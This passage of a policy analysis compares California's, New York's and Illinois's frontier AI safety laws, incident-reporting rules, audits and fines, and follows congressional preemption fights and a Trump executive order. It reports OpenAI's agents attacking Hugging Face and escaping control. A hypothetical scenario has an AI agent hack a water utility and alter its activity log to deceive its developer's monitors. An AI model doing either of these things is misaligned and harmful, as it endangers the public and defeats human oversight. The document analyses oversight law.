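State bills had begun to resemble each other before Newsom signed SB 53. In July 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) compared three of them, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and found that they had converged on transparency, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047. All three avoided some of that bill's most disputed provisions, such as liability for developers.

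New York's bill still kept more of SB 1047 than California's did. Two Democrats, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, sponsored it, and two Republican senators co-sponsored it. It passed the Senate 58–1 and the Assembly 119–22 in June 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *S6953B / A6453B*.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) would have banned a large developer from deploying a model if doing so would have created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also covered distillation, in which a developer uses a large model to train a smaller one with similar abilities. A model distilled from a frontier model would have counted as a frontier model itself if the computing used to train it cost more than $5 million.

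Hochul had until 20 December to sign or veto the bill. A New York governor who dislikes parts of a bill can sign it in return for a promise that the legislature will pass agreed changes, called chapter amendments, early the next year. Legislators have a strong reason to accept, since the governor may otherwise veto the whole bill. In one negotiation, Hochul got a result similar to the one California reached through a veto of SB 1047, an expert report and a second bill, SB 53.

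Governor Hochul first proposed replacing the RAISE Act with something close to SB 53, as Transformer's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* reported. AI companies had lobbied hard against the original bill, and an industry-funded super PAC had begun to campaign against Bores. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), the talks nearly broke down before legislative leaders won some changes to her proposal. Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 and the amendments on 27 March 2026.

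In her signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul complained that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She had a point, because the bill did not define an unreasonable risk and developers could not have known how a court would interpret the term. But the amendments removed the ban when they could have made it more precise.

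The table compares the June 2025 bill with the amended law, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

| Subject | Passed in June 2025 | In force from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | Those that have spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Distilled models | Covered above $5 million in computing costs | No separate rule |
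| Scale of harm | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage |
| Deploying a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Banned | No ban |
| Safety tests | Records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests | Published summaries of assessments and results |
| Incidents short of actual harm | Several kinds, if they show an increased risk of critical harm | Only deception of the developer that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk |
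| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Risks from internal use | No regular reports | Confidential summaries, normally every three months |
| Court orders against violations | Available under the act | Not provided for in the act |
| Maximum fines | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Hochul reportedly wanted a flat $1 million fine (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025), so the higher fine for repeat violations was a concession to legislators.

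The amendments also delayed the law. The June bill would have taken effect in March 2026, 90 days after Hochul signed it and four months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. It did not exempt incidents during tests, and it counted the critical failure of a technical control as a possible incident. OpenAI could still have argued that the escape did not show an increased risk of critical harm, but its case for not reporting it would have been much weaker than under SB 53.

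### What New York requires

Large frontier developers must register by 1 January 2027. They register by filing a disclosure statement with the company's names, addresses and contact people. A privately held company must also list everyone who owns at least 5% of it, or did in the previous five years. Developers renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially.

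New York will publish the names of registered companies, giving it the official list that California lacks. However, the penalty for failing to register is weak. The state can charge $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid share of the cost of running the system. A full year of daily penalties would total $365,000, less than 0.1% of revenue for an AI company that takes in more than $500 million.

Large developers' remaining duties, such as publishing a safety framework and summarising the risks of internal use, mostly follow California's. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. However, only large developers can be fined under the act, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, so a smaller developer that conceals an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under it.

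The reports go to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. DIGIT may write rules requiring further reports or publications. If the definition of an incident misses important events, DIGIT may be able to ask for information about them without a new statute, though a company might challenge a rule that went far beyond the current law's text.

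*NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reports that DIGIT made its first full-time hire only in September 2026. DIGIT opened the registration portal on 10 November, the same day Hochul launched a research centre at Binghamton University with $55 million in donations and capital funding. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that the centre will test advanced AI systems independently and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks.

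Attorney General Letitia James brings the cases for the larger fines. On 17 November she announced an AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency Unit under Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in her office. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) says the unit will also assist other investigators and draft policy proposals. The unit was still hiring six weeks before the law's effective date, but New York will have lawyers assigned to AI cases from the first day, which may help it avoid California's slow start.

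### Illinois and the audit requirement

Illinois's SB 315 began in January 2025 as a technical change to a law on predatory lending, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) including testing requirement*. In May 2026 senators replaced its text with a frontier AI bill. Legislators had already proposed much of its content in other bills. One had the same title as SB 315 and also provided for planning a public computing service. In another, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, Democratic Representative Daniel Didech proposed outside audits.

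Didech sponsored SB 315 in the House. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* classifies its sponsorship as broadly bipartisan. The Senate passed the bill 52 to 5, and the House passed it 110 to 0 on 27 May (AnIntent, 2026, citing NBC News). OpenAI supported the bill, while technology trade groups opposed it. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, ten days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

The final text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to register from January 2027 and renew every year. Incident reporting also begins in January 2027. The duties to publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor each year begin in January 2028.

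A company's framework might promise that outside biologists will test any model that scores above 70% on a virology exam. The auditor would check whether the company gave the model the exam, whether the biologists did their tests and whether the company described the results truthfully. The law does not require the auditor to decide whether 70% is a sensible threshold. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) explains that the audits confirm that companies comply with their own standards. A company with a weak framework could therefore pass easily.

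The company chooses and pays its auditor. To limit the conflict of interest this creates, the law forbids either party to have a financial interest in the other and bars payment that depends on the findings. The company must give the auditor access to unredacted documents, but it can require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no notes.

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a copy redacted for reasons such as protecting trade secrets and cybersecurity. State officials may request the report, but the company can redact their copy for the same reasons, so the auditor may be the only outsider who sees the full evidence.

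The Illinois audit requirement still adds to what SB 53 requires. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a watchdog group had to infer from public documents whether OpenAI had followed its framework. An Illinois auditor could have asked to see the safeguards. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have enough authority.

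Illinois protects the same narrow group of whistleblowers as California. They can use the attorney general's workplace rights hotline. Large developers must also let them report concerns anonymously and internally, and must update them monthly on any investigation. The final RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections of its own, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

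| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Compute threshold | 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Revenue of a large developer | Over $500 million | Same | Same |
| Catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage | Same | Same |
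| Registration | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| If lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection in the act | Staff who work on critical risks | None | Staff who work on critical risks |
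| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| First public summary of incidents due | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 |

### One incident in three states

A hypothetical developer has $3 billion in annual revenue and customers in all three states. It uses its newest model, which took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, as an agent to maintain the company's own software. On Monday 1 March 2027 an engineer notices gaps in the agent's activity log. Nobody has been hurt, but by 9 a.m. on Wednesday her colleagues have established that the agent broke into a water company's control system and then altered the log to hide this from the developer's monitors.

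The three states define a critical safety incident in almost identical words. Three of the four kinds require actual harm, so only the fourth, which covers deception, could apply here. The agent deceived its developer and subverted its monitoring during routine work rather than in a test. The company then has to judge whether the episode shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. It very probably does, since the agent could have endangered a whole town's water supply.

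In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours start when the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred. If that happens at 9 a.m. on Wednesday, the reports are due by 9 a.m. on Saturday 6 March. In California, the developer has until 18 March. If the agent still controls the pumps and might poison someone, the developer must alert the police or another suitable authority by Thursday morning under all three laws.

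An official might argue that the clock started on Monday. A gap in a log probably isn't enough to support a reasonable belief, but the rule has a weakness, because a company that investigates slowly also postpones its deadline.

The developer could send nearly the same document to all three states, since each requires the date, a short description and the reasons the event qualifies. If the developer reported to none of them, and this was its first violation, the fines could reach $1 million in each state, which together would equal 0.1% of its annual revenue.

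If the agent broke into the water company but left the log alone, the danger to the public would be the same, but no state would require a report because the agent did not deceive its developer. The June 2025 version of the RAISE Act probably would have required one, because it covered a model acting on its own without a user's request if this showed an increased risk of critical harm.

New York and Illinois copied California's definition, including the gap that let the Hugging Face attack go unreported. Illinois legislators could not have known about the attack when they voted, but legislators in a fourth state would have less excuse for copying the same wording now.

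### The RAISE Act 2.0

At the end of October 2026, Gounardes and Assembly Member Jordan Wright introduced a much stricter bill, which they call the RAISE Act 2.0. It would apply to frontier developers that have spent more than $1 billion on development over three years, according to *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (Fox-Sowell, 2026). Unlike the current revenue test, this spending test would include a company that has raised billions from investors but has nothing on sale.

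State-licensed examiners would evaluate each company's safety practices and risk assessments. This goes further than the Illinois audit, which uses the company's own framework as the standard. BKReader's *New York Lawmakers Crack Down on AI* adds that developers would have to assess their risks every 90 days and that fines could reach $1 million a day, or $3 million a day for later violations. At $1 million a day, a company's fines would exceed the June 2025 bill's $10 million maximum for a first violation after ten days.

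Under the most ambitious provision, companies would report every quarter how much of their AI research they had automated, and would have 72 hours to tell the state about a significant increase. DIGIT could then limit the computing power a developer used for training or automated research, if necessary to reduce catastrophic risk.

For example, a company might report that AI agents now design and run most of its experiments, work that people did three months earlier. If its safety team could no longer check the results before the next experiments began, DIGIT could restrict the agents' computing power until the team caught up. To use this authority well, DIGIT would need staff who could tell a dangerous acceleration from a useful one, and it has only just begun to hire.

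The proposal is an early test of the idea that transparency laws lead to stricter ones. California's working group expected disclosures to provide evidence for later rules. But in New York, the sponsors proposed the stricter rules two months before the first law took effect, so DIGIT had no mandatory incident reports to learn from. Gounardes pointed to frightening headlines, while Ben Snyder of Encode, one of the groups behind both SB 1047 and SB 53, cited the Hugging Face attack, greater public awareness and the lack of a federal policy.

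The first law has helped in a different way, by creating an office that a second law can strengthen. The politics have also changed. Hochul had insisted on weakening the original bill, but in September she said that the state might require safeguards such as a "kill switch", according to Spangler.

In early November the bill was still in the Senate Rules Committee. The legislative session ends in December, so unless legislators act before then, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill in 2027. It will then face the same lobbying and bargaining over chapter amendments as its predecessor. New York has shown that a stricter proposal can quickly follow a transparency law, but that proposal has not yet become law.

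### Whether the state rules conflict

Lawyers disagree about how these statutes fit together. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, described the Illinois law as part of an emerging patchwork. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) concluded that the three states had essentially created a national framework.

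The three laws differ, but a company can obey all of them at once because none forbids anything that another requires. It can write one safety framework, with the detail New York requires, and publish it everywhere. It can also report incidents to every state within 72 hours, hire one auditor a year and register in two states.

John Bailey's October 2026 comparison for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, supports this reading. Bailey found the same core duties in all three laws. He favours starting with transparency because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) also describes the laws as very similar in scope and substance, with the Illinois audits as the main exception.

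Developers still have to deal with three sets of officials, who may read the same definition differently, and help fund two oversight systems. But according to Bloomberg Government, these laws place their main duties on a handful of companies. The states could also reduce the duplication. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that New York share confidential reports with other states through an existing platform for financial regulators.

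Both newer laws also allow for a federal standard. If the federal government adopts equivalent rules on incident reports, New York can let companies follow those instead. Illinois would accept compliance with federal rules in place of its whole act if those rules also required independent audits.

Critics often support the patchwork argument with counts of bills. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, Thierer, of the R Street Institute, cited more than 1,000 pending AI bills, including over 130 in New York. Most such bills are unrelated to frontier models. More frontier laws may come. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, but these also follow the common pattern and rely on published safety frameworks.

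Thierer also objects that Sacramento and Albany should not dictate AI policy for the entire country. This objection is harder to answer, because making the state laws more alike does not address it. Illinois lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up about 40% of the US AI market (Dougherty 2026), so a developer can hardly avoid these states' rules, and people in the other 47 states had no vote on them.

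So far those rules mostly require companies to publish and report, which has little effect on other states. A limit on computing power would affect them more, because if DIGIT stopped a company from training a larger model, the company could not train it for customers in Texas either. Fu and Phillips-Robins found that Congress has often intervened when one state's rule was about to bind everyone, and the RAISE Act 2.0 would come far closer to doing that than any frontier law now in force.

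## Attempts in Congress to override state AI laws

Members of Congress began trying to override state AI laws in May 2025, four months before California enacted the first frontier AI law. Every attempt so far has failed or stalled, largely because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and Republicans, who have supplied most of the support for preemption, hold 53 seats. Supporters have therefore tried to attach preemption to bills that Congress had to pass, or have offered Democrats federal safety rules in return for their support.

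### Three forms of override

A moratorium bars states from making or enforcing AI laws for a fixed period and need not replace those laws with federal rules. A federal standard that replaces state rules is often called a ceiling, because states cannot require more. A minimum standard, or floor, applies everywhere but lets states set stricter rules.

Suppose Congress considered requiring developers to report critical safety incidents within ten days. New York's deadline is 72 hours, California's is normally 15 days, and Texas has none.

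| Federal law | Deadline in New York | Deadline in California | Deadline in Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium with no federal rule | None | None | None |
| Ceiling of ten days | Ten days | Ten days | Ten days |
| Floor of ten days | 72 hours | Ten days | Ten days |

Congress can combine these forms. A ceiling can expire after a few years, or cover only how companies develop models and leave states to regulate how people use them. Congress can also let state attorneys general enforce a federal rule that their legislatures cannot change. A bill's content matters more than its label, since a ceiling with very weak federal duties would work much like a moratorium.

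### The moratorium in the 2025 budget bill

House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium into their 2025 budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing almost any law that regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, apart from general laws that treated AI like other technology. The bill ran to about a thousand pages, mostly about taxes, health care and immigration, and passed the House on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for it, said afterwards that she had not known about the moratorium and would have voted no if she had.

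Republicans used the budget bill because the Senate can pass certain budget measures by a simple majority, under a procedure called reconciliation. The Byrd rule bars provisions from such bills if their effect on federal spending or revenue is merely incidental. A plain ban on state laws has hardly any effect on the budget, so Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal money. Under the version that went to the Senate floor, states would have had to suspend their AI laws to get a share of $500 million in new broadband funding.

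This also eased a constitutional problem. As Fu and Phillips-Robins pointed out, the Supreme Court does not let Congress order states not to legislate. But Congress may, within limits, attach conditions to a grant, because a state can turn the money down.

California might well have turned the money down. Divided equally among 50 states, $500 million is $10 million each, a small sum for a state that wants to regulate its largest industry. But Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, argued that the wording also endangered money from an existing broadband programme worth about $42 billion, of which California's share was nearly $1.9 billion. Cruz denied this, so state officials deciding whether to enforce an AI law would have had to guess which interpretation a court would accept.

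Seventeen Republican governors asked congressional leaders to remove the moratorium, and 40 attorneys general from both parties had already objected to the House version. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had a particular reason to worry because her state had recently passed a law to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices.

On 29 June Blackburn and Cruz agreed on a compromise. It cut the moratorium to five years and exempted laws on subjects such as child safety and the use of a person's voice or likeness, provided they did not place an undue burden on AI. Child-safety groups and others argued that this condition could cancel the exemptions, because almost any rule about AI burdens it somehow. Blackburn withdrew from the deal the next day and offered an amendment to strike the moratorium. The Senate adopted her amendment by 99 votes to 1 at about four in the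 morning on 1 July, during a long series of amendment votes, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting against.

### Reading the 99–1 vote

The moratorium had already lost before the vote, so the near-unanimous result does not show near-unanimous support for state AI laws. The Senate's 47 Democrats and independents opposed the moratorium, so an amendment to strike it needed only four Republican votes. Once Blackburn and a few colleagues had decided to oppose it, the other Republicans could not save it. Voting for it would have invited attacks from governors and parents' groups without changing the outcome, and Cruz himself voted to strike it.

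Senators' later conduct is better evidence of their views than that vote. Four of the 99 later worked on bills that would have overridden state AI laws. In March 2026 Blackburn released a draft called the Trump America AI Act, which would have replaced at least some state AI laws with a national standard, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. By September, Cruz was negotiating another bill with John Thune, the Senate majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported from a Reuters story that this draft would also have overridden state laws.

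The vote shows that a broad moratorium with no federal rules behind it could not get even a simple majority in a Republican Senate, and that few senators wanted to defend one in public. The Senate has never voted on preemption in exchange for a federal standard, so this vote cannot tell us how many senators would accept that trade.

### The defence bill

Supporters tried again that November through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets military policy. Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades, so it attracts proposals that could not pass alone. The House and Senate had each approved a version without AI preemption, and leaders of both chambers were negotiating a final text. Members normally vote on that text as a whole, so if it had included preemption, opponents would have had to vote against the entire defense bill to stop it.

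Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said that Republicans were considering the idea, and President Trump called for a single federal standard, either in the defence bill or in a separate one. But House leaders published no text, so supporters could not say which state laws would survive, and opponents could assume the worst. Democrats and some prominent Republicans, including Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, objected.

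The managers of a must-pass bill also have a strong reason to remove anything that might stop it from passing. The final text needed Democratic votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and preemption put those votes in doubt. In early December Scalise conceded that the defence bill was not the right place for preemption and said that Republicans would look elsewhere. Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* records that Congress did agree on a set of provisions on how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI. Trump turned to an executive order instead.

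### Arguments over a single national rule

Supporters of preemption often argue first that complying with many states' laws is expensive. A company that sells in every state may have to hire lawyers to read each state's AI laws, which a small firm can afford less easily than Google can. This is a fair objection to state AI laws in general, but a weak objection to the three frontier laws, which closely resemble each other and apply mainly to very large companies.

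The national market is a good reason for Congress to take charge of model development and leave most uses to the states. Colorado can regulate how a Denver employer uses a hiring tool without much effect on anyone in Ohio, but a state that limits the training of frontier models limits it for the whole country. Dividing authority this way would do little for a startup that struggles with different chatbot rules in different states.

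Supporters also warn that state rules will slow American companies and help China. Writing a safety framework or an incident report costs very little compared with training a frontier model, so the existing frontier laws are unlikely to have much effect on the race with China. A limit on computing power, such as New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would allow, could have a large effect. In that case the federal government would have an advantage over the states, because it could ask China to accept a similar limit.

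Federal expertise is probably the best argument for overriding state AI laws. Judging whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon may require classified information and weapons scientists, and the federal government has both. But the federal body with the most relevant job, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is small. CAISI, a Commerce Department office that tests advanced models, has an appropriation of about $15 million a year, according to a question-and-answer paper from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026).

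These are mostly arguments for a federal rule. They don't justify removing state rules without replacing them, which the 2025 moratorium would have done. If the House version had become law and survived in court, California could not have enforced SB 53 until 2035. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, no enforceable state law or federal statute would have required developers to report such incidents.

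Some supporters answer that a moratorium would have given Congress time to write a proper national law. But it would also have given Congress less reason to write one, because AI companies free of state rules for ten years would have had little to gain from federal regulation. Carmakers, for example, had asked for a national emissions standard only when state rules threatened them.

A federal ceiling avoids this problem but can stop states from dealing with new harms. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, raised this objection to the June 2026 draft, saying it would turn the current floor on state AI legislation into a federal ceiling. His objection is especially strong because AI changes quickly and Congress seldom revises technology laws. A well-funded agency with the power to update the rules would address much of it, but only if the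 president wanted the agency to use that power.

### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Two more Republicans and two more Democrats joined them. The draft would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. In exchange, it would have imposed federal duties on frontier developers, which the moratorium did not do.

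The draft's duties for large developers resembled those in California's law. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), these developers would have had to publish safety frameworks that covered catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use. The revenue threshold and the scale of catastrophic harm were the same as California's. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) found that this part of the draft borrowed heavily from the California, New York and Illinois laws.

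In some ways the draft was stricter than the state laws it was modelled on. It relied on independent verification organisations, outside bodies that would audit developers, and Illinois was the only one of the three states to require anything similar. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that the draft called for audits twice a year, while Illinois requires one a year. Fines could have reached $1 million a day, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation. The draft would also have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, almost seven times its existing budget, and let it pay technical experts more than ordinary federal salaries.

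Trahan's office described the draft as "federalizing" SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law. State attorneys general would have enforced the new federal standards, so New York's AI enforcement unit would still have had a role. But Roll Call noted that the text did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. The draft would also have displaced a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another California law on watermarks, hidden marks that identify AI-generated content.

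The draft protected state laws on the use or deployment of AI, but courts would probably have had trouble separating use from development. A law requiring a company to test a model during training is plainly about development, and one requiring a chatbot to tell children it is not human is plainly about use. The original RAISE Act's ban on deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk was harder to classify, because a company could often comply only by training the model differently. California's lawsuit against OpenAI would have had a better chance of surviving, because the state's nuisance and unfair competition laws do not specifically regulate AI.

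The draft quickly drew opponents who disagreed with one another. Carson called preempting state laws a "generational mistake", and his group had begun an advertising campaign in Trahan's home state that week. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an AI safety group, praised the draft for taking loss of control seriously but said it did too little to justify preemption. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) also reported opposition from industry and labour groups, though it considered the draft the best chance yet of significant federal action.

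Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, gave perhaps the most careful assessment. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged it harmful on balance because its preemption was so sweeping. He wanted Congress to fix the draft and then pass it. His position suggests that the dispute had narrowed since 2025. Many who had fought the moratorium were now willing to discuss terms.

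Which preemption terms people could accept depended partly on how they saw the three-year limit. Supporters saw preemption as a modest concession because Congress would have to renew it or let states legislate again. However, SB 1047, SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law all passed in less than two years, so three years without new state laws on model development would have been longer than the whole history of frontier AI legislation up to that point.

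### The FRONTIER Act and the Senate talks

Obernolte and Trahan responded by cutting the draft down to its frontier safety provisions, which they introduced on 23 July as a separate bill, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that they had gone from discussion draft to formal bill in seven weeks, which is fast for Congress. They introduced the bill two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, although most of the text must have been written before the admission.

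The bill set duties that varied with a developer's size, including independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Its preemption was narrower than the June draft's, but the sponsors still wanted one national rule. In the accompanying press release, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte), Scott Peters praised the bill's uniform standards as an alternative to a fifty-state patchwork. Peters was one of the eight California Democrats who had asked Newsom to veto SB 1047.

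House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Attention had moved to the Senate, where Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were discussing a stronger law. According to Stan, it would have required developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could have blocked the release of an unsafe model, and the company could have challenged the decision in federal court.

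The senators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts, who would verify and test their models. The senators also had not settled how much power the government should have to stop a release. In *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, Gold (2026) still considered their bill the most likely route to a law that year. Less than three weeks later, in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, Everett and Gold (2026) reported that it was unclear whether the senators could introduce a bill before the November election. The negotiators published no text, so nobody outside the talks could tell which state laws the bill would have overridden.

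Trump's opposition made compromise harder because Republican senators had little reason to accept a difficult bargain that he might reject. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described him in mid-September as still opposed to regulation.

In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had written and been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would have overridden some state AI laws. It would have let the government block a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

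California's SB 53 uses almost the same figures to determine which risks a company has to write about. Anthropic's draft would have used them to limit when the government could act, and would also have required officials to show that the danger was imminent. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release. Anthropic said that the draft reflected policies it had recommended publicly since June.

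### Three proposals in December 2026

By early December the leading proposals had dropped the override. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three of them: a revised version of Trahan's FRONTIER Act; the MONITOR Act, from the California Democratic senator Adam Schiff; and the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. None has become law. All three would leave stronger state laws in place, create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

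| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Who evaluates models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
| Condition for releasing a model | No binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Must meet government safety standards |
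| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Evaluators would test models before a company released them or used them internally. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties, so Hugging Face might have had a claim against OpenAI under such a law. CAISI could also require companies to keep their models' capability growth within set bounds and maintain a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this authority as enough to ban fully automated AI research.

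The bill's sponsors published an outline on 19 November and, according to Targeted News Service, the draft text on 2 December. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling". Maloy, the only Republican behind any of the three bills, stressed that it left room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. Emergency orders to halt a model would be available almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months, which would be mid-2028 if the bill became law in January 2027.

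Hashim and colleagues describe the absence of preemption as a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. Trahan's proposals support this view. In June she proposed a three-year freeze, but by December her bill no longer overrode stronger state laws. The campaign against her first draft and the attack on Hugging Face are both plausible reasons for the change. The revised bill may have gained support among safety groups but lost its most important Republican, Obernolte. He has not formally joined it, although Trahan says the two are still talking.

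A federal floor would also not address the argument about the national market. Suppose CAISI let companies increase their models' capabilities at a certain rate, and New York then set a stricter limit on computing power. A developer that wanted to stay in New York would have to follow that limit when training models for everyone else. The strictest large state could still decide how companies develop frontier models, so companies that want a single predictable rule would have little reason to support the bill.

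Unless Congress passes these proposals before its term ends on 3 January 2027, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will control the new Congress, but a bill will still need 60 votes in the Senate and either Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override his veto. Democrats will therefore need Republican support, and preemption is the most obvious concession they could offer.

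## The White House, the courts and state AI laws

President Trump also tried to restrain state AI laws without Congress. On 11 December 2025, days after House leaders gave up on putting preemption in the defence bill, he signed Executive Order 14365, which directed federal officials to sue states, withhold grants from them and look for existing powers that might override their laws. A year later, the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws all still stand. In September 2026 the White House took a different approach, persuading six companies to make voluntary safety promises.

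### What a president can do about a state law

Federal statutes override conflicting state laws. Federal regulations can too, but only if Congress has given an agency the power to make them. An executive order is an instruction from the president to the officials who work for him, so it does not bind governors or state attorneys general. *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Bullock, 2025) points out that Trump's order does not purport to preempt any state law. SB 53 took effect as planned, three weeks after Trump signed the order.

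A president can still put pressure on states over their AI laws. The Justice Department can challenge a law in court, but it has to persuade a judge. Agencies can attach conditions to grants, within the limits Congress has set, or claim that an existing statute lets them regulate AI. White House officials can also lobby governors and legislators, which requires no legal authority.

Such pressure can work even when its legal basis is weak. Suppose a governor has a frontier AI bill on her desk while her state is waiting for $300 million in federal broadband money. Her lawyers may tell her that the state would probably win a lawsuit over the money. But if the lawsuit would take three years, she may decide to delay the bill.

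### Lawsuits and the missing list

In the order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump argued that start-ups could not cope with 50 sets of rules, that some states were forcing companies to build ideological bias into their models, and that some state laws regulated business beyond the state's borders. The only specific law he mentioned was Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination.

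A draft that leaked in November had also criticised SB 53 and dismissed catastrophic risk from AI as speculative. The final version omitted both passages. Bullock thought this made it "merely probable" rather than "virtually certain" that the administration would target SB 53.

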